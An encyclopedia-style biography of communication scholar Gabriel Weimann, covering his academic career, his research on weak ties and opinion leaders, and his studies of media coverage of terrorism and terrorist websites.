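# Gabriel Weimann: communication scholar of terrorism, the internet and AI

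## Education, academic posts and honors

Gabriel Weimann (born 1950) is an Israeli communication researcher who studies how messages reach and affect people. He taught at the University of Haifa from 1981 until 2020, when he became professor emeritus. He is now a professor at Reichman University, a private university in Herzliya, and a senior researcher at its International Institute for Counter-Terrorism (ICT). According to the ICT's *Prof. Gabriel Weimann*, he has published nine books and more than 180 papers and reports. Their subjects range from election campaigns and cable television to horoscopes and newspaper reports of suicide, but he is best known for his work on terrorism.

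Weimann argues that communication scholarship can help explain terrorism. His argument rests on the "theater of terror", the idea that modern terrorists stage their attacks for an audience they reach through the media. If that is right, understanding an attack takes some knowledge of news coverage, persuasion and audiences, as well as of weapons and politics. He began studying terrorist groups' websites in the late 1990s, when the groups were starting to publish for themselves on the internet. More recently he has studied their use of generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request.

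### The doctorate under Elihu Katz

Weimann received his doctorate from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 1981. Weimann's *My Publications* lists his dissertation as a 279-page work in Hebrew on "Conversation Networks as Communication Networks", meaning everyday talk as a channel for news and influence. His supervisor was Elihu Katz, an American-born sociologist who had founded the university's communication institute and led the team that set up Israeli television in the late 1960s.

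Katz had made his name with the theory that Weimann wanted to challenge. In the 1940s, many researchers assumed that the mass media acted powerfully on a passive public. The Columbia University sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues studied how voters made up their minds during a US presidential campaign and found signs that conversation with other people mattered too. They suggested, at first only as an idea, that media content reaches many people through others who pass it on and interpret it. They called this the two-step flow. Opinion leaders, whom Weimann also calls "influentials", are the people in the middle, whose views others around them seek or follow. Katz took the idea as the hypothesis for his doctorate at Columbia and published the results with Lazarsfeld in 1955 as *Personal Influence*, which became one of the founding books of the field.

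Weimann (2022), in *אליהוא כ"ץ*, a Hebrew memoir of his teacher Elihu Katz, describes how he became Katz's student. He applied for a doctoral place in the late 1970s without ever having studied communication. Katz did not know him, had plenty of good candidates and was tired after a day of interviews. Weimann told him that he was interested in opinion leaders and the two-step flow. When Katz asked why those, Weimann answered that he thought they were wrong. He regretted it at once, but Katz became alert, questioned him closely about his objections and accepted him the same evening.

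Weimann is the only source for the story, which he told in a tribute some forty years later, and the dialogue probably became more polished in retelling. But the story fits an article Katz published with Yonatan Fialkoff in 2017, "Six Concepts in Search of Retirement", which included both opinion leaders and the two-step flow among the concepts to retire.

Katz also offered a simple example of content analysis, which would become one of Weimann's main methods. With Brenda Danet, Katz had studied how people plead with officials, such as customs officers, and what kinds of argument they use. Weimann recalls that during one supervision meeting, Katz reported with delight that he had tried the same scheme on the Amidah, the central prayer of the Jewish service, and had found appeals to norms, altruism and mutual benefit. In a full content analysis, a researcher chooses a set of categories, assigns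 each item in a defined body of texts, images or websites to a category, and counts the results. A second person usually codes some of the items as a check. The counts show what a newspaper or website presents to its readers, but finding out what readers make of it takes a survey or an experiment.

Some of Weimann's early articles stayed close to the interests of his teacher, Katz. In 1982 Weimann published one on which persuasive appeals work on bureaucrats and another on what people get out of reading horoscopes. The horoscope article was in the style of "uses and gratifications" research, which Katz had helped to found and which starts from the needs that audiences bring to the media.

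Weimann and Katz disagreed about whether terrorist attacks could be media events, a concept Katz had developed with the sociologist Daniel Dayan. Media events are live broadcasts that hold the attention of whole nations at once, such as the moon landing or President Anwar Sadat's visit to Jerusalem in 1977. Katz and Dayan sorted them into contests, conquests and coronations. Weimann proposed a fourth kind, "coercions", for large terrorist attacks. Katz objected that broadcasters initiate and plan a true media event, so an attack forced on them by people seeking publicity should not qualify. According to Weimann, the attacks of September 11, 2001 changed the minds of both Katz and Dayan, and their later work included "disruptive" media events, such as terrorist attacks.

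### Four decades at Haifa

The biographical reference entry *Weimann, Gabriel* gives the fullest list of his ranks at Haifa: lecturer from 1981, senior lecturer from 1984, associate professor from 1989 and full professor from 1996. He chaired the Department of Sociology and Anthropology from 1988 to 1991 and became chair of the Department of Communication in 1994. An author's note from his publisher, SUNY Press's *Gabriel Weimann*, lists him as both chairman of communication and associate professor of sociology. He was also academic director of Emek Yezreel College, in northern Israel, in 1989–90, and from 1987 he taught at what the reference entry calls the Israeli Academy for National Security.

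Sources differ on when Weimann began teaching at Haifa. The reference entry dates his first post there to 1981, but *Gabriel Weimann*, an archived 2004 profile from the United States Institute of Peace, gives 1984. The most likely explanation is that he held two jobs at first, as the entry also lists a lectureship at the Hebrew University from 1981 to 1984. Haifa also promoted him in 1984, which may have contributed to the later date. The better date is 1981, because the entry dates each rank separately.

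Weimann mostly taught the subjects he researched. The University of Haifa's *Prof. (Emeritus) Gabriel Weimann* (2013) lists undergraduate courses on the effects of mass communication and on television, graduate courses in research methods, and seminars on election campaigns, social networks, international propaganda, and modern terrorism and the mass media. By his own count, students voted him best lecturer ten times. He and Sheizaf Rafaeli also supervised Nirit Weiss-Blatt's doctorate, completed in 2016, on a topic related to the two-step flow. According to the University of Haifa's *Dr. Nirit Weiss-Blatt*, the dissertation dealt with technology bloggers and their place in the flow of information.

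### Reichman University and ICT

In 2020, the year he became emeritus at Haifa, Weimann took up a full professorship at the Interdisciplinary Center (IDC) Herzliya, a private college. IDC became a university in 2021 and was renamed Reichman University after its founder, Uriel Reichman, so older documents use the earlier name. The International Institute for Counter-Terrorism (ICT) is a research institute within the university, with its own board of directors and senior researchers, who often also hold teaching posts there. ICT's notes to an episode of its podcast on terrorists and generative AI list Weimann as head of its Media and Terrorism Desk.

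Sources differ on which school of the university he belongs to. ICT places him in the Lauder School of Government, Diplomacy and Strategy. Reichman University (2025) lists him under the Sammy Ofer School of Communication in its annual list of staff publications, with two book chapters and three articles for the year. Two of those articles appeared in the *Journal of Information Warfare*, whose author's note, *Gabriel Weimann*, places him in the School of Government.

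A link to both schools would explain all of this, though no document mentions one. If he belongs to only one, it is more likely Lauder, where the ICT profile, the podcast notes and the journal all place him. The communication school better fits the subject of his work, which may be why the list places him there. Another ICT profile omits the Reichman professorship and mentions a visiting post at the University of Maryland. It may date from around 2020, when he was moving between the two posts.

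### Visiting posts and the Washington fellowships

Weimann has held visiting posts in five countries, most often in the United States.

| Country | University | Years |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Stanford University | 1985 |
| | University of Pennsylvania (Annenberg School) and Lehigh University | 1991–92 |
| | Hofstra University | 1996 |
| | American University, Washington | 2005, 2006, 2008–10 |
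| | University of Maryland | 2011, 2018–20 |
| Canada | Carleton University, Ottawa | 1984 |
| Germany | University of Mainz | 1988–89 |
| | Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU), Munich | 2014 |
| Singapore | National University of Singapore | 1997–98 |
| China | New York University in Shanghai | 2015 |

The *Journal of Information Warfare* also mentions a visiting professorship at Georgetown University in Washington, but gives no date. Weimann does not include it in his own list of posts.

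Some of these stays were more substantial than others. At Mainz he held a research fellowship from the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, which supports foreign scholars in Germany. The foundation dates the start of its support to September 1, 1988 and names the communication researcher Hans Mathias Kepplinger as his host. He is listed as a visiting professor at Munich, but LMU, in *Gabriel Weimann*, calls him a visiting fellow of its Center for Advanced Studies and dates the stay to June to July 2014.

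Hans-Bernd Brosius, who invited Weimann to Munich, had long collaborated with him. Their first joint article, a statistical study of whether international terrorism is predictable, appeared in 1989, and they wrote together through much of the 1990s. After his year in Singapore, Weimann and Baruch Nevo published a book in Hebrew, *The Singaporean Enigma*, in 2001.

Two fellowships in Washington contributed more to Weimann's reputation on terrorism than any of his university posts. From October 2003 to July 2004 he was a senior fellow at the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress founded to help prevent and end conflicts, and worked there on *Terror on the Internet*. From September 2013 to May 2014 he was at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, where he did the research for *Terrorism in Cyberspace*. Each institution published the book he worked on there, the Wilson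 Center jointly with Columbia University Press.

Sources differ on his title at the Wilson Center. The Center's own page, *Gabriel Weimann*, calls him a former Public Policy Fellow, while a speaker's profile of the same title from Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, dating from the time of his fellowship, calls him a "Senior Fellow". Weimann also reports a second Wilson Center fellowship in 2018, but the Center lists only the 2013–14 term.

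### Prizes, fellowships and grants

Lists of Weimann's honors, his own included, tend to run prizes together with money for travel and research, and even with a seat on the academic board of VOX-Pol, a European research network on online extremism. The prizes proper are fairly few:

- a research prize from the International Sephardic Education Foundation (1986)
- the Wally Langschmidt Award for Communication Research, from South Africa (1995)
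- a research prize from the University of Haifa (2000)
- an award for the top paper in political communication at the 2006 conference of the National Communication Association, the American scholarly society, which he shared with Galit Marmor-Lavie
- Reichman University's Best Researcher Award (2025)

The last of these does not appear among the honors in the university's 2025 report, under either the government school or the communication school. That is weak evidence against it, since the report relies on online forms that staff fill in themselves, and he may not have entered it. A "Distinguished International Award" from the Australian Research Council is more doubtful as a prize. Its dates, 2016–2019, match those of a research grant he had from the same council, so it was probably part of that funding.

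Fellowships and grants to work or study elsewhere, including the two Washington fellowships, make up much of Weimann's long list of awards. The US government's Fulbright program supported him in 1984–85 and again in 2000, the second time to attend an institute on the American political system. The Humboldt Foundation supported him in 1988–90 and 1993–94, and the Berman Center at Lehigh University in 1991–92. He also had two grants to attend the Salzburg Seminar, an international meeting in Austria, one of them from the Sasakawa Foundation.

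Weimann's research grants show how his subjects changed. In 1985 Canada's multiculturalism ministry funded his work with Conrad Winn, his co-author on *Hate on Trial*, a 1986 book about public opinion and the trial of the Holocaust denier Ernst Zündel. That year Canada's Solicitor General funded another project with Tom Gabor, with whom Weimann later published on crime reporting. The German research foundation DFG supported his work with Brosius in 1993. The Israel Democracy Institute funded his studies of campaign coverage in the Israeli elections of 1996 and 1999.

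After 2001, Weimann's sponsors were more often bodies concerned with crime and security. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, gave Weimann and the criminologist Edna Erez $275,000 for a 2007–2009 project on terrorism and crime on the internet. The project led to a 160-page content analysis of jihadist forum discussions, which they wrote with Aaron Weisburd and submitted to the institute in 2011. The Australian grant paid for research on the audiences of violent extremist material online in Australia and the United Kingdom. In 2016 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe paid for an online course module on countering terrorism on the internet.

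### Editorial posts

From 2012 to 2015 Weimann edited *Media Frames*, the journal of the Israel Communication Association, which later published his memoir of Katz. He has been on the editorial boards of the *International Journal of Public Opinion Research* and *Studies in Conflict and Terrorism* since 2010, and Reichman's 2025 report also lists *Kesher*, an Israeli journal. All three have published his articles. Of these, *Studies in Conflict and Terrorism* has most regularly published his work on terrorism, from a first survey of terrorist websites with Yariv Tsfati in 2002 to an article on hate on the messaging service TamTam in 2026. Weimann has therefore helped run one of the main journals in his field as well as writing for it, though journals commonly publish members of their own boards.

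## Research on personal influence and press coverage of terrorism

Before he turned to the internet, Weimann studied communication mainly with quantitative methods. He mapped who talked to whom in a kibbutz, tested how news reports affected their readers, and compared the number of terrorist attacks with the coverage they received. His idea of the theater of terror dates from this period.

### Weak ties and marginal people

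The two-step flow describes how media content travels from an opinion leader to the people nearby, but not how news gets from one circle of friends to the next. The American sociologist Mark Granovetter had proposed an answer in 1973. A person's close friends tend to know one another, so they have usually heard the same news. Acquaintances move in different circles, so a weak tie, a link between acquaintances, may be the only bridge between two groups of friends.

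Weimann tested this in an Israeli kibbutz, a communal village whose 280 members were few enough for him to map their conversations. Granovetter (1983) describes an early version of the study, from 1980, in *The Strength of Weak Ties*, a review of the research that followed his original article. Weimann measured the strength of a tie by how long it had lasted, how important it was and how often the two people were in contact.

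He then looked at sets of three people. If Anna talks to Ben, Ben talks to Carmel, and Anna also talks to Carmel, the set is "transitive", or closed. Weimann used a computer program to compare the number of closed sets with the number expected by chance. Networks of strong ties had significantly more closed sets than chance would produce, but networks of weak ties did not, and some had fewer. A closed set contains no bridge, because if one link breaks, news can still travel through the other two. Weak ties more often leave the set open, so they can connect the group to people outside it.

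In *The strength of weak conversational ties in the flow of information and influence* (1983), Weimann followed eight actual messages through the kibbutz, six of them items of information and two that involved making a decision. He measured how quickly, accurately and credibly they traveled, which ties they used, and whether they stayed within a group or crossed into another. Weak ties served as the bridges between groups. He suggested this was partly because acquaintances usually have only one kind of relationship, such as working together, while close friends may also be neighbors or relatives.

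According to Granovetter, Weimann found that information moved faster and was more credible between people with strong ties, and that most of the influence also went through those ties. Weimann therefore proposed a division of labor in which a new idea enters a group through a member's acquaintance, and the members then make up their minds by talking to people they are close to. Gossip also traveled mainly through weak ties, and Weimann thought this helped a kibbutz enforce its common rules as it became more varied and divided.

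In *On the Importance of Marginality* (1982), published in the *American Sociological Review*, Weimann examined who matters in the two-step flow. The traditional opinion leader is at the center of a group and is well placed to persuade it. As Simply Psychology's *Two-Step Flow Theory* explains, Weimann complicated this picture by pointing to people at the margins who connect several separate circles. They are better placed than the central leader to bring in news from outside.

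The sociologist Noah Friedkin, who had tested Granovetter's theory on university scientists, accepted that weak ties can carry new information between groups but doubted that they do so regularly, since a single bridge is only a possible route. Weimann partly answered this objection by following real messages. But he followed only eight, and in a village of 280 people even a "weak" tie may join two people who see each other every day. His results are better evidence that weak and strong ties serve different functions than of how much information each carries in a city.

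### *The Influentials*

By the 1990s the concept of opinion leaders had become less popular. Weimann's encyclopedia entry *Communication, Twostep Flow of* attributes the original two-step flow model's decline to growing criticism. Critics objected, for example, that many people hear the main news directly from the media and that the model divided the public too neatly into leaders and followers.

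In *The Influentials* (1994), Weimann tried to save the concept by revising it. He treated influence as a matter of degree that depends on personality, knowledge and social position together, rather than as a role that some people have and others lack. He had laid the groundwork in a 1991 article. The title of its German version refers to *Persönlichkeitsstärke*, or strength of personality, a measure developed by the pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann and her institute. Respondents say, among other things, whether they like to take the lead and whether they often give others advice. Such a scale can find influential people at any level of society, but it relies on how they describe themselves. A network study such as the one in the kibbutz is a useful check because it shows whether others actually turn to them.

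Weimann and his longtime co-author Hans-Bernd Brosius later looked for the two-step flow in a much larger population. Their 1996 paper *Who sets the agenda?* examined agenda-setting, the process by which issues come to seem important to the public. They compared the news on the major German television networks from 1990 to 1993 with 28 surveys, each of more than 1,000 people. Certain people, whom they called "early recognizers", picked up new issues from the media and spread them to others. Issues also moved from the public to the media. Brosius and Weimann concluded that these findings revived the two-step flow "to some extent".

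Watts and Dodds (2007) raised a more basic challenge. They cited *The Influentials* as evidence of how central opinion leaders had become in communication research. In most of their computer simulations of how opinions spread, however, large waves of influence depended less on a few influential people than on a critical mass of easily influenced people. These results depend on the simulations' assumptions about how people change their minds, but Watts and Dodds still identified a gap in the survey evidence. Surveys showing that some people influence their friends do not show that large changes in opinion depend on those people.

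### What news reports did to their readers

Weimann's first study of terrorism was an experiment, published in the *Journal of Communication* in 1983 as "The Theater of Terror". The media scholar David Miller described it in a critical 1994 book, in a passage that Powerbase's *Gabriel Weimann on Terrorism and the Media* reproduces. Weimann asked 80 undergraduates at the University of Haifa about their attitudes to terrorism and divided them into matched groups. He then gave them clippings from an Israeli daily newspaper about either the South Moluccan hijacking of a Dutch train in 1975 or the Croatian hijacking of a TWA airliner in 1976. For each hijacking, the students who did not read about it served as the control group.

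Weimann chose these events because they were remote from the students in time, place and politics. Few students would have had strong views about the South Moluccans, a people from the Indonesian islands who wanted their own state. Any difference between the groups was therefore more likely to come from the clippings.

He repeated the experiment with a random sample of 200 adult Jewish Israelis, adding television reports, and published the results in *'Redefinition of image'* (1990). The people who had seen the coverage were consistently more likely than the control groups to agree that:

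- the problem behind the attack was important
- the media should have covered it
- international institutions should solve it
- people should know about the event and its causes

They were also more likely to want to learn more. Weimann attributed the results to the media's agenda-setting and to "status conferral", the idea that a person or cause gains standing simply by receiving attention. He also wrote of an "image improving effect", which surprised him.

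That phrase became a main point of dispute. In 1988 Carleton University in Ottawa published *The News Media and Terrorism*, which opened with Weimann's chapter *The mediated theater of terror*. One of his critics in the volume was Edward Herman, an American economist who wrote widely on media bias. Herman objected that the clippings came from a single newspaper and were not randomly selected. He argued that Weimann seemed to have chosen them for their information, though much coverage is emotional rather than factual. Herman also thought that Weimann had confused recognition with status. He reasoned that readers who have never heard of a group must form some image of it when they read about it, so the image changes "from a blank to a something", even if that something is negative.

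Miller later added that the participants had mostly objected to terrorism before the experiment and still did afterward. Miller also questioned Weimann's assumption that reports of an attack must explain its motive. In their 1981 study *Transnational Terrorism and the Western Elite Press*, Kelly and Mitchell had examined *New York Times* and London *Times* coverage of 158 incidents and found that less than 10% of it dealt with the terrorists' grievances even superficially.

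Herman and Miller are right about the image, since people can agree that a problem is important without approving of those who hijacked a train over it. But the experiments do support the narrower claim that coverage can make people take an unfamiliar cause more seriously while still condemning the violence. That may be enough for some terrorists. Jenkins (1981), in *The Psychological Implications of Media-Covered Terrorism*, described terrorists as hoping to draw attention to their causes and to appear as forces to be reckoned with, neither of which requires the audience to like them.

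The critics also worried that a government could use Weimann's results to justify controlling the press. Weimann replied in *Critics in the Theater of Terror* that he wanted guidelines that the media would create and adopt voluntarily, not "dictates, censorship and repression". Miller answered that in practice voluntary agreements had led to censorship. Miller saw Weimann as one of the "terror experts" who lobbied against a free press, but the editor of the Carleton volume, Peter Bruck, described him as a man of the Israeli left with sympathy for the Peace Now movement.

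### Attacks and coverage in numbers

Weimann and Brosius studied whether coverage leads to more attacks, which an experiment on readers cannot show. They used a chronology compiled by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that recorded the details of each international terrorist attack.

They began by asking whether attacks follow a pattern at all. *The predictability of international terrorism* covers 5,589 attacks from 1968 to 1986. Weimann and Brosius found a clear trend over time and what they called an almost constant periodicity of one month. The model that fitted best was a "first-order moving average". Leaving the trend aside, its general form is:

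x(t) = m + e(t) + b × e(t−1)

Here x(t) is the number of attacks in a given month, m is the average, e(t) is that month's chance departure from what the model predicts, and b is the share of the previous month's departure that carries over. If b is positive, an unusually high number of attacks in one month tends to raise the number in the next month, but not in later ones. The model has no recurring cycle. The number of victims rose over the period but was otherwise unpredictable.

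Enders, Parise and Sandler (1992), in *A time‐series analysis of transnational terrorism*, found much longer cycles in the total number of incidents from 1970 to 1989, one of 7.2 quarters (nearly two years) and another of 18 quarters (four and a half years). These cycles can coexist with a link between one month and the next, which a method that looks for cycles across several quarters will not pick up. But having both makes it harder to speak of a single rhythm of terrorism that the media might explain.

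In *The Newsworthiness of International Terrorism* (1991), Weimann and Brosius examined which attacks become news by comparing the RAND records for 1968 to 1980 with coverage on the three American television networks and in nine newspapers from various countries. The best predictors of coverage were the harm to victims, the type of attack, who carried it out and whether anyone could be held responsible. Editors seemed to decide first whether to report an attack and then how much space or time to give it, and different features mattered for each decision. The importance of each feature also changed over the years.

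In *The Contagiousness of Mass-Mediated Terrorism* (1991), Brosius and Weimann tested the "contagion hypothesis", that coverage of one attack encourages others. They compared figures for coverage and attacks at various time lags to see whether heavy coverage tended to come before more attacks. They found "partial support" for the hypothesis and a significant contribution from the media, especially the American networks.

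A time series of this kind can show that coverage came first and that attacks followed more often than expected by chance. That rules out some explanations, but a third factor may still have caused both. A war or a new campaign by one group could produce a widely reported attack in March and another attack in April, even if nobody had watched the news. The authors' earlier finding makes this a serious problem, because if violent months tend to follow one another anyway, coverage of the first will appear to predict the second.

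Researchers can reduce the problem by accounting for earlier attacks. A stronger test would use changes in coverage caused by unrelated events, such as an earthquake that pushes an attack off the front pages. If fewer attacks followed when coverage dropped, coverage would be a more likely cause. *Is Terrorism Contagious?* (2019) reports that scholars, officials and journalists have considered the question of contagion for decades and reached different conclusions.

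### *The Theater of Terror*

Weimann brought these studies together in *Theater of Terror* (1993), written with the Canadian political scientist Conrad Winn. Weimann and Winn treat attacks as symbolic events meant to change what distant audiences think about and how they see it. In the theater metaphor, attackers choose the stage and the moment, and cast victims for what they represent.

The metaphor was not new. The RAND researcher Brian Jenkins had written in the 1970s that "terrorism is theatre", aimed at the people watching.

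Schmid (2023), in *Prevention of (Ab-) Use of Mass Media by Terrorists (and vice versa)*, traces this idea to the anarchists of the late 19th century, who called their bombings and assassinations "propaganda of the deed" and relied on the new mass-circulation press to spread the message. The standard modern example is the Palestinian attack on Israeli athletes at the 1972 Munich Olympics, which reached a television audience of up to 800 million. Abu Iyad, a leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization, later said the aim was to use the concentration of media in Munich to give the struggle international resonance, "positive or negative".

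Weimann and Winn added systematic evidence. They used RAND's records for 1968 to 1986, which give the method, place and time of each attack, the type of target, and the victims' occupations and nationalities. They combined these with patterns of news coverage and research on public opinion. This evidence fits the metaphor, but it cannot easily prove the attackers' intent. An attack on an embassy may attract cameras because its planners wanted them there, or because embassies are newsworthy. Statements like Abu Iyad's are better evidence of what attackers wanted, though only for the attacks they describe.

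The metaphor can also mislead by suggesting a single audience. Schmid lists at least ten, including the enemy government, people who fear being next, the terrorists' own members, rival groups and distant neutral publics. Weimann's experiments tested only the last of these audiences, since the participants had no stake in either hijacking. The results cannot show how coverage affects potential recruits or people who fear being attacked next.

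If the thesis is right, editors face a dilemma. The public needs to know about attacks, and a newspaper that ignores one will lose readers to a competitor that covers it. Yet full coverage gives the attackers the audience they wanted and may spread fear out of proportion to the danger. The study of newsworthiness adds to the dilemma, because if editors give more attention to attacks that do more harm, they may reward terrorists for doing more harm. Weimann and Winn suggested that the media should report on foreign attacks as sensitively as they sometimes report on attacks at home, but they did not call for silence.

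Two of Weimann's other books also deal with media effects. *Hate on Trial* (1986), his earlier book with Winn, is about the Zündel trial, which raised a similar worry about giving publicity to extremists. *Communicating Unreality* (2000) is a 440-page study of how the mass media reconstruct reality for their audiences. In an article from the same year, Weimann and Jonathan Cohen wrote that "some genres have some effects on some viewers", a cautious answer to the question of whether television shapes how viewers see the world.

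### Eight conditions for psychological warfare

In 2025, Weimann returned to the effects of staged violence with two articles on psychological warfare, which uses messages and threats to weaken an enemy's will. In *Eight Conditions for the Success of Psychological Warfare (Part 1)*, he argues that nobody had systematically worked out what makes it succeed. He searched the main works on the subject, along with military history, strategy, psychology and communication science, and identified eight conditions, including military victories, the targeted use of violence, control of the information space, and credibility.

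In *Predicting the Success of Psychological Warfare (Part 2)*, Weimann applied the model to two online campaigns, Russia's against Ukraine and Hamas's against Israel. He concluded that the eight conditions explain well why the campaigns differed in effectiveness.

Two cases are too few to test such a model. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 256 possible combinations, and two campaigns can cover at most two of them. If the more successful campaign met five conditions that the other did not, any one of the five might explain the difference, or none might, since the two wars also differ in many other ways.

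The word "predicting" is also too strong, because Weimann already knew a good deal about how both campaigns had gone. He had studied one of them closely in *Coping with Hamas's Psychological Warfare during the Gaza War* (2024), in which he and Dana Weimann-Saks described how Hamas filmed and streamed its massacre and used hostages to put pressure on Israelis. The reasoning also risks being circular, since it is easy to judge a campaign credible because it worked.

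Two cases can still be useful. They show how to apply the model, and they could have proved it wrong, because a single success that lacked one of the eight conditions would show that the condition is not necessary. A real test would need many more campaigns, including failures, and people who rate the conditions without knowing how each campaign turned out.

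## Observing terrorists on the internet

Weimann used content analysis to study terrorist websites, which kept changing. His team searched for the sites, saved copies and coded the text and pictures. Then they searched again, since a site might move or vanish within days. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) dates the start of the project to 1997, while Weimann usually counts from his first search in 1998. He was still running it in 2014.

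### The study with Yariv Tsfati

Weimann and Yariv Tsfati, a colleague at Haifa, published a first article on the subject in Hebrew in 1999. Tsfati and Weimann (2002) then compared searches made in January 1998 and January 2002. They used search engines such as AltaVista, Yahoo and Google to look for organizations on the US State Department's lists of terrorist groups. They found 16 sites belonging to 14 organizations in 1998, and 29 sites belonging to 18 in 2002. The groups included Hamas, Hezbollah, the Basque ETA, the Tamil Tigers, Peru's Shining Path and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo.

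Tsfati and Weimann acknowledged that an American government list gives an official view of who is a terrorist. They cited Edward Herman, the economist who had criticized Weimann's experiments in the 1980s, among those who would put agencies and allies of the United States on the list instead.

Because there were so few sites, they mostly described the content rather than counting it. The typical site looked like that of an ordinary political movement, with a history of the group, biographies of its leaders, a map of the disputed land, press releases and sometimes a shop selling T-shirts and badges. Most sites didn't mention the group's attacks, though many showed rifles or masked fighters in their emblems. The sites emphasized censorship and political prisoners, which were likely to win sympathy in democracies.

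When the groups did justify violence on their sites, they argued that they had no other choice, that their enemy was the real terrorist, that they were weak and persecuted, and that they really wanted peace. Tsfati and Weimann found no direct calls for violence. The groups asked visitors to sign petitions, give money or write letters, and the Zapatistas provided a link for e-mailing Mexico's president.

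Hezbollah was the main exception. It published daily figures on its operations and the Israelis it had killed, because it wanted Israelis to press their government to leave Lebanon. It also addressed soldiers' parents and answered e-mails from Israelis. In 1999, after returning the body of an Israeli naval commando, it announced on its site that the coffin also held the remains of other soldiers. The families were furious, and a bitter dispute with the army followed. This is the article's best evidence that a terrorist website affected anyone, but it comes from events in Israel, which coding web pages could not have revealed.

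The finding that most sites hid their violence may partly reflect the languages searched. The 1998 search covered only English sites, which a group would write largely for foreigners, whom it had most reason to reassure. The 2002 search added Arabic and found long discussions of military operations on the Hamas site. Al-Qaeda does not appear among the groups studied in either year. Tsfati and Weimann also wrote of "most" or "almost all" sites without giving percentages, and they did not report whether a second coder reached the same judgments.

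### Two reports, two threats

During his fellowship at USIP, Weimann wrote two reports, both published in 2004. According to USIP's *Terror on the Internet Online Press Kit*, they drew more hits online than anything the institute had published before. One covers how terrorists use the internet to communicate and organize, and the other covers cyberterrorism, or terrorist attacks on computer systems. He kept the subjects apart because he thought officials and journalists were preoccupied with cyberterrorism, which had not happened, and were neglecting terrorists' everyday use of the internet.

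Weimann (2004), in *How Modern Terrorism Uses the Internet*, identified eight uses, which he said sometimes overlap.

| Use | Example |
|---|---|
| Psychological warfare | Al-Qaeda's sites repeatedly announced a coming "large attack" on the United States |
| Publicity and propaganda | Hezbollah's press office invited journalists to contact it by e-mail |
| Data mining (gathering information) | A captured al-Qaeda computer held structural details of a dam, downloaded from the internet |
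| Fundraising | The IRA's site took donations by credit card |
| Recruitment and mobilization | Sympathetic sites helped bring tens of thousands of Kurds onto the streets within hours of the arrest of their leader Abdullah Öcalan |
| Networking | Jihadist sites and forums connected supporters in Chechnya, Indonesia, Lebanon and elsewhere |
| Sharing information | David Copeland, who planted nail bombs in London in 1999, had downloaded bomb-making manuals |
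| Planning and coordination | US officials found thousands of encrypted messages, the last from September 9, 2001, on the computer of an arrested al-Qaeda suspect |

The evidence for these uses differs. Anyone can see propaganda by visiting a website, but planning is mostly hidden, so for that Weimann relied on press reports and intelligence contacts. Such sources can be wrong. In his last example, he described the owner of the computer, Abu Zubaydah, as the man who "reportedly masterminded" the September 11 attacks, but four months later the official commission on the attacks attributed that role to Khalid Sheikh Mohammed.

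In the second report, *Cyberterrorism*, Weimann (2004) adopted a strict definition from the computer scientist Dorothy Denning. To count as cyberterrorism, an attack must have a political or social aim and cause violence, or at least enough harm to create fear. Defacing a website or flooding it with traffic is therefore usually protest or a nuisance. By this standard, Weimann found no recorded case of cyberterrorism.

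He then followed Denning in asking whether vulnerable targets exist and whether anyone has both the skill and the motive to attack them. He accepted that such targets exist. In a 1997 exercise, 35 US government hackers had broken into dozens of important Pentagon systems using software that anyone could download. But he found little sign of terrorists capable of such attacks. Al-Qaeda's captured laptops suggested that its members used the internet to prepare physical attacks. After a 2002 war game at the US Naval War College, officials concluded that a devastating attack on the country's networks would take $200 million and five years of preparation.

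Reporters also debunked some of the best-known scares. The *Washington Post* had described a 12-year-old hacker as a few keystrokes from opening the floodgates of an Arizona dam, but journalists at CNet found that the boy could not have controlled the dam. Weimann thought such stories spread partly because many people gained from them, including technology companies that wanted security contracts after the dot-com crash and some politicians who wanted to look vigilant.

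The finding of no cases depends partly on the definition's high bar, and the lack of past cases is weak evidence about a new kind of attack. Weimann allowed for this, warning that younger terrorists would be better with computers and that success against conventional terrorism might push groups toward cyberattacks. His judgment has held up fairly well so far. The best-known later attacks on infrastructure, such as the one that cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015, came from hackers working for states.

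### *Terror on the Internet*

Weimann (2006) brought this research together in *Terror on the Internet*. USIP's press kit describes eight years of monitoring on four continents, with experts in more than 20 languages. Team members read forums without taking part and hurried to download material that would disappear within minutes. They stored texts, pictures and analyses in a database. Weimann also interviewed officials about how they countered terrorists online.

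The book divides terrorists' uses of the internet into communicative ones, such as propaganda, and instrumental ones, such as raising money. It gives many examples, including a Hamas children's website that promoted suicide bombing. *Terrorists on the Net* (Meyers, 2006) recounts Weimann's description of how the September 11 plotters went online to research American flight schools, check flight times and buy their tickets.

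In his review of *Terror on the Internet*, Jackson describes how the web changed the theater of terror. When a group had to send a videotape of a killing to a television station, the station could refuse to show it. Once groups could post videos themselves, they no longer needed the station, and broadcasters began to justify showing gruesome footage on the grounds that it was already "out there".

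Jackson also repeats the book's account of a Google search for terrorist handbooks in May 2005, in which Weimann found 7,900 pages that referred to such manuals, about twice as many as he had reported in 2004. A search of this kind would include news stories and warnings about the manuals, so the total does not measure how many pages offered one to download.

The book ends with two chapters on countermeasures and the harm they do to civil liberties. Weimann had warned in the first USIP report that tools for tracking people online would help governments, especially authoritarian ones, violate their citizens' rights. He wrote that democracies would "hand the terrorists a victory" if they restricted their own internet out of fear.

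In 2002 he and Tsfati judged that blocking terrorist sites would do more damage than the sites themselves, and would not work anyway. Israeli hackers had knocked all of Hezbollah's sites offline in October 2000, but the sites came back. In Technology Review's *Terrorists Increasingly Turn to the Internet*, an interview about the book, he was somewhat more willing to see material removed. He proposed an international security body to alert internet companies to terrorists on their servers, because he did not want Yahoo or Google to decide who is a terrorist. He believed in a "golden path" that would limit both terrorism and the loss of freedom. But the new body would still have to decide who is a terrorist, and would face the same disputes as the State Department's list.

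### How many terrorist websites?

The growing number of terrorist websites became the most quoted result of the project. The figures do not all measure the same thing.

| Date | Sites | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 16 | Tsfati and Weimann, English-language sites of 14 listed groups |
| 1998 | 12 | USIP's press kit and Weimann's later slides |
| January 2002 | 29 | Tsfati and Weimann, English and Arabic sites of 18 listed groups |
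| 2003 | 2,650 | Weimann's later slides |
| 2003–04 | "hundreds" | Weimann's first USIP report, including supporters' sites |
| Early 2006 | 4,800 | USIP's press kit |
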